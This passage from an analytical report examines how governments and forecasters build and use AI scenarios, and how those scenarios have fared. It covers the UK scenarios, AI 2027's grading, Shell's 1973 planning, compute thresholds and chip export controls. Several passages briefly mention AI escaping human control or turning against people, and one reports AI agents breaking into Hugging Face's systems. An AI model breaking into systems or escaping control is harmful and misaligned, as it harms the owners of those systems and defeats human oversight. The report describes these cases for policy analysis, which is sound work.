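| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, global cooperation from 2 to 1 |
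| None | Augmented Growth | New |

Some of these changes correct the first edition's reasoning. For example, the officials decided that AI could not displace a large share of the workforce unless far more firms adopted it, so they raised adoption from 3 to 5. Other changes reflect developments in AI since the first edition. The 2026 scores are relative to mid-2026, and even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those available then, so Open Frontier's lower capability score does not mean that its AI is weaker than in the 2023 version.

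AI Disappoints, the pessimistic scenario, proved the least accurate. In it, capabilities improve only somewhat after the early 2020s, and investors look for the next big thing. By 2026 the officials thought AI unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", and even in Slow Burn, their new lower limit, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. That limit soon looked too low as well. The officials describe AI at the bottom of their capability scale as able to support scientific discoveries but unable to drive breakthroughs autonomously. Three months after this description was published, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Slow Burn does allow AI to outperform experts where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics, so the scenario may still hold for other sciences.

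The list of uncertainties held up much better than the scenarios built on it. Officials reviewed the five factors for the new edition and concluded that they still covered the main questions about AI's future. A department with little time could reasonably keep the factors for several years and rewrite the levels every few months.

Slow publication left the first edition even more out of date. Its cover is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. Its introduction calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google had dropped 14 months before publication.

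### Two axes, nine questions and role-play

Many scenario workshops use a simpler method, in which planners choose the two factors they find most uncertain, draw them as crossed axes and write a story for each of the four quadrants. The four stories are easy to remember, but any other important factor has to fit into one of them.

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. According to its account of the method, the think tank used morphological analysis because it wanted to handle more than two dimensions. It also sorts the scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the technology, but these two axes are only a guide for readers. They form four quarters, so at least two of the five scenarios must share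 one.

The think tank started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, and another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers, but only 144 pairs of answers to check. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts. The finished set has five scenarios, each with two endings, and doesn't include probabilities.

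The team cut the 512 combinations to 210 and gives four examples of what it excluded. Some of these exclusions depended heavily on judgment. For example, the team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download) do not lead to large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse mattered more for policy, not because it considered such futures unlikely. A government using these scenarios to decide whether to restrict open models would therefore not see the futures that most favor leaving them unrestricted.

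The other rule excludes futures in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone, the American lead over China is under a year, and no international agreement exists. The team considered this combination contradictory. It is contradictory if the leading developer is American, but not if it is Chinese, because the American lead over China is then necessarily under a year. The rule therefore removes every future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead and there is no international agreement.

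The think tank also included numbers in its scenarios, which allows a rough check against actual results. Its Take-off scenario has AI scoring 1.21 by the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, the test of machine learning research. The gradual scenarios start from 0.75 in 2024 and rise in steps of roughly 0.05 to 0.1. AI Digest recorded a score of 1.13, though from a lower starting point. On this one measure, 2025 looked most like the fastest of the five scenarios.

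Abdelwahed and colleagues want to replace much of the scenario workshop with software. An analyst describes the actors, the events that can occur and their effects, and a program finds every outcome it can reach within a set number of events. In a test with six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021, the program's scenarios included wars between five of the 15 possible pairs. Those five pairs included all three wars that broke out among the countries in the next five years. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three about 2% of the time. But Abdelwahed and colleagues already knew about the wars when they described their method in 2026, so this is much weaker evidence than a list published in advance. The clearer advantage is speed, because an analyst can rerun the program whenever the situation changes.

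Some organisations bring officials together to discuss a scenario, because software cannot show how they would react to it. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, organised it with the Privy Council Office, which advises Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They received a background paper beforehand and discussed its scenarios in small groups.

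The organisers combined three variables: how fast capabilities grow, how reliably people can control AI, and how many developers are near the frontier. They chose five scenarios for 2030:

- **AI Stall:** AI stays near its current level but becomes easier to control.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is advanced and mostly controllable but still below human level overall, and society depends on it in fragile ways.
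- **Hypercompetition:** two or more developers have superintelligent AI that they can control.
- **Hyperpower:** only one does.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody can control the superintelligent AI that exists.

The main conclusion was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including human-level or superintelligent AI within five years. The discussion was always likely to reach this conclusion, because the organisers had chosen scenarios that would highlight neglected security risks, and three of the five involve superintelligence. The advice may still be right, since preparing for a severe risk can be sensible at a probability of 10%. But the number of scenarios involving superintelligence doesn't indicate how likely it is.

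Participants in a role-play exercise have to make decisions as well as discuss them. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, they play senior American officials at a crisis meeting. In one, "Robot Insurgency", they must choose a response to cyberattacks on the United States without knowing whether a foreign government, a criminal group or an AI acting on its own is responsible. Such a game can expose problems that a written scenario may not, such as a missing legal power or an agency that nobody thought to invite.

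Some evidence also suggests that role-play helps people predict decisions. Green (2002), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations*, described six real conflicts to different groups and asked how each had ended. People using unaided judgment were right 28% of the time and game theorists 37%. Groups that acted out the parties' roles reached the correct outcome 64% of the time. However, Green's participants chose from a short list of possible outcomes, and the conflicts were between people or organisations with recognisable interests. In an AI crisis, forecasters may not have such a list, and the parties' interests may not be recognisable.

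### AI 2027 as a measuring stick

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a single detailed storyline that splits into two endings. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander, his co-author on *AI 2027*, judged the earlier scenario remarkably accurate in Astral Codex Ten, though it put American restrictions on chip exports in 2024 instead of 2022 and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that had not happened. Its accuracy is weak evidence for the method in general, because people remember the 2021 scenario that came true and forget the others.

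The group wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would probably happen next. They scrapped the first complete version and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played companies and governments, and received comments on drafts from more than 100 people. Some of the dates came from the causal models described earlier.

In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially, and by early 2028 AI is superintelligent. China steals the leading American model, and the race between the two countries leads both to neglect safety. AI that does not share human goals could turn against people as early as 2030. If developers manage to align it, a small group of company owners and officials ends up with most of the power. Alexander suggested reading this as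 roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

Because the story has dates and numbers, the AI Futures Project can use it as a measuring stick. The group checks whether events are broadly following the storyline, estimates how fast they are moving compared with it, and adjusts its view of later dates. A simple way to calculate the pace is:

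pace = time the scenario takes to reach today's level / time that has really passed

If AI takes 16 months to reach a level it reaches after 12 months in the scenario, it is progressing at 75% of the scenario's pace. Dividing the scenario's time to each remaining milestone by 0.75 gives new dates.

The first results appeared in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, and found most of the other predictions on schedule. Weighting each category of prediction equally gave between 58% and 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

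In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the change from the earlier estimate may come from their dropping some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power. They calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone about 20 months after its publication in April 2025, so a pace of 70–90% would put the milestone between about February and September 2027. Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it.

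The scenario did worst on politics and public opinion. In "China Wakes Up", a section set in mid-2026, the Chinese Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a priority. The AI Futures Project saw no sign of this by August. The scenario's largest numerical error concerned public attention, since the survey the group had chosen as a measure showed no increase. The group thinks that AI has become much more prominent and that it may have chosen the wrong survey. Even if that is true, a forecaster who replaces a measure after a miss should still count the miss.

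Some of the story's details about companies and countries were close to what happened. In the story, the best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, and by August 2026 the measured gap was about seven months. The leading company in the story has enough security to keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but the group judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that standard.

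These results show the limits of using one number for the pace, which works if the world is following the scenario's path at a different speed. By August, AI capabilities were fairly close to that path, but the Chinese government and the American public were not. A minister could use the 75% figure to estimate when AI will be able to write most software, but not when voters will start to demand action.

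The pace can also change quickly. In August, AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was far behind the scenario's timeline. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that it was five months ahead. Naam extends the criticism of METR's chart to the scenario, arguing that, on the same company data, it greatly overstates the length of tasks AI can complete. Both could be right, because a company can speed up its research with AI that still fails at long tasks.

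Outsiders have also begun to check the predictions. *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each prediction one of six grades, from "confirmed" to "not yet testable", and a page of evidence for and against it. AI agents collect the evidence, and a person approves every change of grade. The tracker is only partly independent, because it uses the AI Futures Project's grading as one of its reference points.

### Do scenarios improve judgment?

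Scenarios are supposed to protect planners from tunnel vision and from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first idea or number they meet. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed. One reason is that a good story can make an event seem more likely than it is.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) demonstrated the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda to 142 students and asked which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

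Professional planners can mistakenly judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension. Adding a cause made a suspension seem more than three times as likely, even though a suspension with a specific cause cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

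The effect matters most for long, detailed stories. If a scenario has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the previous one, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A reader who finds every step convincing may still think the whole story is probable. This is an argument against treating *AI 2027* as a forecast of everything in it, but a weaker argument against the measuring-stick method, which is concerned with the pace of events and allows for individual predictions being wrong.

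Writing several scenarios can cause a related error. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported experiments in which specialists on Canada and Japan assigned probabilities to a full set of possible futures. The Canadian questions included whether Quebec would secede. The specialists next worked through scenarios that broke these futures into more detailed ones and explained how each might happen. They then raised their probabilities for so many futures that the totals came to well over 100%, even though only one of the futures could happen.

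Suppose an expert gives Quebec a 20% chance of leaving Canada. The expert is then asked separately about secession after a recession, after a failed constitutional deal and after a change of government in Ottawa, and may find each story fairly convincing and give it 15%. The total is now 45%, though the expert has learned nothing new about Quebec. The open-minded thinkers whom Tetlock calls "foxes" were more susceptible to this error than the "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea. Foxes usually made better forecasts, but they could imagine more ways for things to happen and overestimated the likelihood of each.

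Anyone who attaches probabilities to scenarios can partly fix this problem by defining scenarios that do not overlap, adding an "anything else" category and rescaling the numbers to 100%. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities, but its readers may still form impressions of how likely each scenario is, and nobody checks whether those add up to 100%.

Other experiments had more encouraging results. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, had business students give a best guess and a confidence range for uncertain quantities, then work with scenarios and answer again. Their ranges generally widened, which was probably an improvement because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. But when scenarios seemed too extreme, the students rejected them and gave narrower ranges than before. A scenario meant to make planners question their assumptions can therefore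 strengthen those assumptions if the planners find it absurd.

The students in such experiments had no real decision to make. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) reports three field experiments with freight transport experts who did this kind of planning for a living. The experts assessed possible infrastructure investments before and after considering how these would perform in different scenarios.

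The exercise did not reliably make the experts less confident. After using a single scenario, they judged an investment more favourably if it did well in that scenario and less favourably if it did badly. After using several, they tended to prefer more flexible investments, which would leave more options open. For AI planning, this suggests that an official who has read only one scenario will favour whatever policy works best in it, and that an official who has read a varied set is more likely to favour a policy that can be changed.

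None of these experiments shows that scenarios led to better results. Wider ranges and flexible investments are sensible when the future is uncertain, but flexibility costs money, and planners who always pay for it will sometimes pay for flexibility they don't need. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to follow real decisions for years and compare them with similar ones made without scenarios. Advocates usually cite the experience of a single company rather than a comparison of this kind.

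### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

The popular story about Royal Dutch Shell's scenario planning contains three claims that each need separate evidence: the planners foresaw the oil crisis, the company prepared for it, and Shell rose from one of the weaker big oil companies to one of the strongest. Peter Schwartz, who later led Shell's scenario work, helped spread this story in *The Art of the Long View* (1991).

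The planners foresaw a jump in oil prices, which they expected by the time the existing agreement between companies and producers ended in 1975. Pierre Wack described his team's reasoning in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). The team considered what the government of each oil-producing country would want. Some countries, such as Saudi Arabia, already earned more than they could usefully spend. Oil left in the ground was a better investment for them than money in the bank, so they had good reason to limit production while Western demand kept growing.

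In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios to Shell's top managers, one in which producers restricted the supply of oil and prices rose sharply, and another in which there was no crisis and growth continued. War between Egypt, Syria and Israel began in October 1973, Arab producers cut supplies, and by January 1974 the official price of Saudi oil had risen from about $3 a barrel to $11.65. As Abdelwahed and colleagues note, Shell's scenarios had been about producers' revenues and the supply of oil, not about war. The team had identified the growing pressure on oil supply, but not what would trigger the crisis or when.

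If one story includes a crisis and another does not, one of them will always turn out roughly right. The team's main achievement was to argue that the comfortable story was nearly impossible, because it needed three separate miracles to happen together. This argument was close to a forecast, so the best-known success of scenario planning depended on the planners telling managers which future to expect. The British officials declined to do that in their AI scenarios.

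People outside Shell also saw the danger. In April 1973 James Akins, the US State Department's leading oil expert, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* subtitled "This Time the Wolf Is Here". Other companies could read this warning, so any advantage Shell had must have come from taking it more seriously.

It is less clear how much Shell changed before the crisis. Wack wrote that the 1972 presentation interested managers but that only a minority of the company's main decision-making centres acted on it. He then took the planners' work to managers around the company and tried to change how they saw their own business. In his account, this helped Shell after the price rise. The company understood sooner than its rivals that demand for oil would grow more slowly, so it held back from building new refining capacity and invested in getting more valuable products out of each barrel.

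Most of this evidence comes from people who did the planning, and they disagree. *Shell Scenarios: What Really Happened in the 1970s* (2012), by Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, disputes several popular claims. Shell also made expensive mistakes when its planners were most celebrated. Around the end of 1973, it bought into Gulf Oil's nuclear reactor business, which seemed a natural move for a company expecting scarce and costly oil. Customers soon cancelled their orders, and the venture lost a lot of money.

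Shell's later rise is also hard to credit to the scenarios because the 1970s changed the fortunes of every large oil company, as governments took over oilfields and new production began in the North Sea and Alaska. Each company started with different fields, refineries and customers, so we can't tell from Shell's competitors how it would have done without Wack.

The historian Jenny Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* (2020) that Shell's scenarios helped the company promote its own view of the world's energy future, as well as prepare for that future. If so, the scenarios could succeed by persuading governments and the public, whether or not they improved Shell's investment decisions.

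## How governments have used AI forecasts and scenarios

It is much easier to show that a government knew about a forecast than to show that the forecast changed a decision. Officials attend briefings and commission scenarios for many reasons, and might have acted the same way without them. The strongest evidence of influence comes from laws whose text depends on an expectation about AI. There is plenty of evidence that people used forecasts in planning exercises and political speeches, but very little that the forecasts changed anything.

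### Computing-power thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both identify the most powerful AI models by counting the arithmetic operations used to train them. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 operations. 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a month to perform that many. California's legislators set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They reserved the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

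A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold has to test it for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

Both laws assume that more training computation produces a more capable model, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Scaling laws support only part of this, because they link computation to prediction error and not to particular abilities. In a recital published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, EU legislators acknowledged that the measure was rough, describing training computation as one of several approximations for capability and the threshold as "initial". The measure's great advantage is that a developer can calculate it before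 training begins, when there is no model to test.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time, partly because companies spend more on training and more models cross it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that by July 2024 only one model available in the EU had been officially reported to exceed 10^25 operations, though several others probably had. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models worldwide had passed 10^25 and only two had passed 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

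Kumar and Manning projected how many models would be above each line by the end of 2028. They first estimated that all computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of a published estimate of 3.4-fold a year and the 6.3-fold annual growth in training computation from 2017 to 2023, with the published estimate given three times the weight. They then assumed that 30–40% of the computing power used for AI would go to training models for release, and that companies would divide that share between large and small models much as they had before.

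| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median projection for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (EU) | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations (California) | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The database behind the projection leaves out many less prominent models, so the real numbers could be higher. But some of these models will never be sold in Europe or California.

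The other problem is that better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, it fell about 23-fold in the three years after EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. A model just under the EU threshold today could match one that would have needed about 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year, used about 5 × 10^25, roughly a fifth as many.

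Other methods further weaken the link between computation and danger. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists reinforcement learning and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* says more generally that an efficient model below the compute threshold can have more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one above it.

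These two problems need opposite corrections. If regulators want to cover only the most advanced models, they should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, they should lower it as models need less computing power to gain that ability. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but it would also release models from scrutiny merely because someone had built a bigger one.

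European governments have mostly argued about the first problem. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Article 51, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology develops. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, with tens more models about to exceed the threshold.

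The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its scientific advisers warn about it, but SB 53 has no such provision. Legislators foresaw the problem and wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. They also required California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, treats this review as a safeguard against the law gradually covering more developers than legislators intended. However, the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

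An expectation about computing power clearly shaped the decision in both places, because it determines which companies have legal duties. There is much less evidence that a numerical forecast shaped it. Neither law includes a calculation that supports its number over one three times as large.

### Chip export controls

American export controls are based on the same reasoning, applied to countries. If computing power determines who has the best AI, the United States can slow China's progress by refusing to sell it chips.

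In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department justified the rules mainly by citing what China could do with such chips, including designing weapons, speeding up military decisions and surveilling its population.

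Officials therefore relied on an expectation that computing power would matter more and more, but they published no forecast that anyone could score. Neither Sullivan's speech nor the 2022 rules gave a date for any AI milestone.

In its final days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which tied the controls to the size of AI models by placing requirements on those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning describe its aim as keeping AI leadership with the United States and its allies. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

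The chip rules had already shown that companies can design products to stay under a fixed limit. The 2022 rules applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia quickly designed versions for China with slower connections and almost the same processing power. The Commerce Department dropped the connection limit a year later, after Nvidia had sold many of these chips.

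By mid-2026, supporters of the controls estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and projected that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. Even if that proves right, the value of the advantage depends on when advanced AI arrives. If China had a tenth of America's computing power and the computation needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, China could match today's best American model in about 27 months without more chips. This assumes that its researchers would have access to the same improvements in algorithms.

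A delay of 27 months could be decisive if AI that automates research arrives in 2027 or 2028. The same delay matters much less if such AI arrives in 2045, because China would have time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a strong reason to do so. Someone who expects slow progress could therefore reasonably oppose controls that someone with a shorter timeline considers essential. The expected dates of such milestones should be central to this policy, but the government's public case for it in 2022 did not include them.

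### Scenarios in government departments

The British government first used its AI scenarios publicly in October 2023, when Downing Street released an early version alongside a speech by Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, ahead of the AI Safety Summit. According to City AM's *No10*, the government stressed that the contents were not its policy. The 2026 edition opens with a similar disclaimer.

Such a disclaimer lets officials discuss futures that ministers would not want to endorse, but it also makes the influence of the scenarios harder to trace. The Government Office for Science writes that departments have used the first edition widely and still ask for it regularly. It recommends three exercises:

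- **Stress testing:** officials run a policy through each scenario and note where it fails.
- **Backcasting:** they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.
- **Testing for shocks:** they ask what happens if a policy fails, a trend stops or an unexpected event occurs.

The 2026 edition contains one detailed example, from the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials assumed AI would become highly capable, because the harder question for them was how the health service would deploy, govern and benefit from it. They chose three of the five scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. They then asked how each would affect patients, staff, social care and inequality, and tested their answers in interviews with clinicians, regulators and AI companies.

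The department's assumption of high capability was sensible, because forecasts of AI have often been too low. But it also ruled out the two scenarios in which progress slows, including Slow Burn, the only scenario with the lowest score for adoption. The three remaining scenarios all have fairly wide use of AI. A health service faces an obvious risk that AI will be very capable but hospitals will be unable to use it, because of old computer systems or unresolved questions of liability. The officials may have considered this, since they included adoption among the uncertainties they examined, but none of their starting scenarios described it.

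The example describes the method but no resulting change to the department's strategy or budget. The exercise may have improved decisions in ways that nobody published, since officials rarely announce that they abandoned a weak proposal early. The public evidence shows only that the department used the scenarios, not that they changed its policy.

A finance ministry would also need numbers, but the British scenarios describe the economy mostly in words. In two of them, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, growth depends heavily on assumptions that have little to do with AI's abilities. AI displaces a large share of office workers in both, and only half of those displaced find new jobs. In Transformation Economy, the unemployed spend less and profits flow overseas, which cancels almost all the growth from AI. Growth in Take-Off stays as high as in the decades after the Second World War because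 of an investment boom and luxury spending by asset owners.

The difference between these outcomes would matter more to the Treasury than exactly when AI surpasses human experts. A country with high unemployment and strong growth can tax the growth to support people without work. If unemployment is high and growth is weak, income tax revenue falls while welfare costs rise. The Government Office for Science says more detailed modelling is under way in a cross-government Future of Work Unit and a planned AI Economics Institute. Until that work is finished, the Treasury can use the scenarios to identify questions, but not to decide how much money to set aside.

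The Canadian government's permanent foresight organisation, Policy Horizons Canada, presents four scenarios in *Foresight on AI* through comics, short stories and imaginary documents, some dated 2035. In "Algorithms in the shadows", for example, a woman applies for 22 apartments and gets an instant rejection each time. She does not know that landlords share an AI system, which has penalised her for her brother's late-night visits to look after her son.

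These scenes have no capability scores and little detail on how the world reached that point, so a department could not use them to test the timing of a plan. They are more useful for showing where existing rights would fail. An official responsible for housing law can see that the woman has no way to find out why the system rejected her or to correct the mistake. Policy Horizons says it wants to inform decisions but gives no specific policy guidance. As in Britain, other departments have to work out what to change, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they did.

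Foresight units can also lose political support when their scenarios are unwelcome. The American intelligence community had published *Global Trends*, an unclassified report on the long-range future, every four years since 1997. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced the closure of the group that produced it. Her office said that a draft of the next edition had violated professional standards to promote a political agenda. The closure ended the government's main public source of long-range scenarios while AI was changing rapidly.

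### Forecasts in political argument

*AI 2027* reached a much larger audience than any government scenario. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance apparently read it. In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. That guest was almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, who had discussed the scenario on the show.

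Douthat asked Vance whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. In *AI 2027*, the same fear leads both countries to neglect safety. Two months after the interview, the White House titled its AI action plan *Winning the Race*. The interview is good evidence that the scenario reached a senior official, but the policy that followed was closer to what *AI 2027* had warned against than to what its authors wanted.

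In September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He asked for far more transparency about what happens inside the companies, and for the government to move computing power away from AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each devote around half of their computing power to AI research, and he suggested cutting that share to perhaps 10%.

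This would be a severe restriction. If doubling research effort makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and computing power is the main limit on research, cutting computing power to a fifth would slow progress to about 40% of its previous pace. Whether that slowdown is justified depends heavily on the forecast, because slowing research is much more urgent if automation is two years away than if it is twenty. Transparency would be useful in either case.

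About six weeks after the hearing, Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their median forecast for a similar milestone to 2027. A law based on the date in his testimony would have relied on an outdated estimate by the time Congress passed it.

The hearing, which was not prompted by the forecast, followed a July incident in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo put the number of agents at about a thousand. The incident dominated the discussion, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

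Hawley's proposal does not require anyone to believe a forecast, because a company would owe compensation only after doing harm. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a system for it and China to warn each other about AI incidents. That system would not require belief in a forecast either. Politicians who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive can still agree on measures like these, but the measures work only if a country can recover from the first serious incident.

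Predictions from people inside the industry may influence politicians more than model-based forecasts do. In early September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning "jolted" some lawmakers. Senators from both parties, including Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were already working on an AI safety bill, and the warning may have given that effort momentum.

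Forecasters were also gaining private access to politicians. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Senator Sanders arranged for Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, to brief senators on 16 September with the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark. In an hour, forecasters can warn politicians about a danger but can hardly explain which assumptions a predicted date depends on.

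### Relying on slow progress

Governments can also rely on a forecast that little will happen soon. In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks considered fears of job losses exaggerated and thought humans remained firmly in control. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now "effectively proven wrong". Garrison Lovely quoted both remarks in a December 2025 article for *MIT Technology Review* and also presented the article in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

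As part of his argument, Sacks observed that several companies had models of similar strength and that no developer had pulled far ahead, though some people had expected one to. He thought this competition was healthy but acknowledged that it might not last. In *David Sacks is correct* (2025), published on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with Sacks and saw GPT-5 as evidence against the more extreme predictions, both utopian and destructive.

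The evidence counted against the fastest forecasts. GPT-5's time horizon was about three hours, well short of the eight that Ryan Greenblatt had thought possible, and Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AGI to the end of 2029, from 2028 when he gave it in April. But three hours was still about twice what METR's old trend of doubling every seven months would have predicted from the best model of December 2024. OpenAI also had a more capable unreleased model, which had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July.

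A disappointing product launch in 2025 could make AGI in 2027 or 2028 less likely but could not rule it out. Krishnan did not say how soon AGI would have to arrive to count as "imminent", so nobody can properly score his claim. The acceleration in 2026 has made his claim look much weaker than it did at the time.

It is hard to find a decision that the advisers' view caused. The administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China in July 2025, a month before Sacks's post. In December, Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 and signed an order challenging state AI laws. These decisions are easier to defend if advanced AI is far away, but the administration also had commercial reasons for selling chips and had favoured light regulation from the start. It may have used the belief in slow progress to justify choices it would have made anyway.

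Marcus, who has long doubted that AGI is near, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings of imminent AGI made AI companies far more powerful than they deserved to be and eventually persuaded governments to try to take control of the technology. He still wants much more work on safety and thinks that even 10 to 20 years is not long to prepare. His account is plausible, but the companies' rapidly growing revenue and useful products would have attracted investors and governments anyway.

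Forecasts of slow progress receive less scrutiny than forecasts of fast progress, partly because they give governments less reason to act. Kokotajlo had to give senators a date and a probability to justify a costly intervention. An official who expects little to change can leave existing policy in place without publishing an estimate.

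## How companies and investors have used AI forecasts

AI companies have to commit money based on forecasts because data centres take a year or two to build. A company must decide now how much computing power its customers and researchers will need in 2028. To do that, it needs to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, what the model will be able to do, how much people will pay for it, and when the chips and electricity will arrive. Companies are very good at forecasting text prediction and much worse at forecasting the rest.

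### Predicting loss before paying for it

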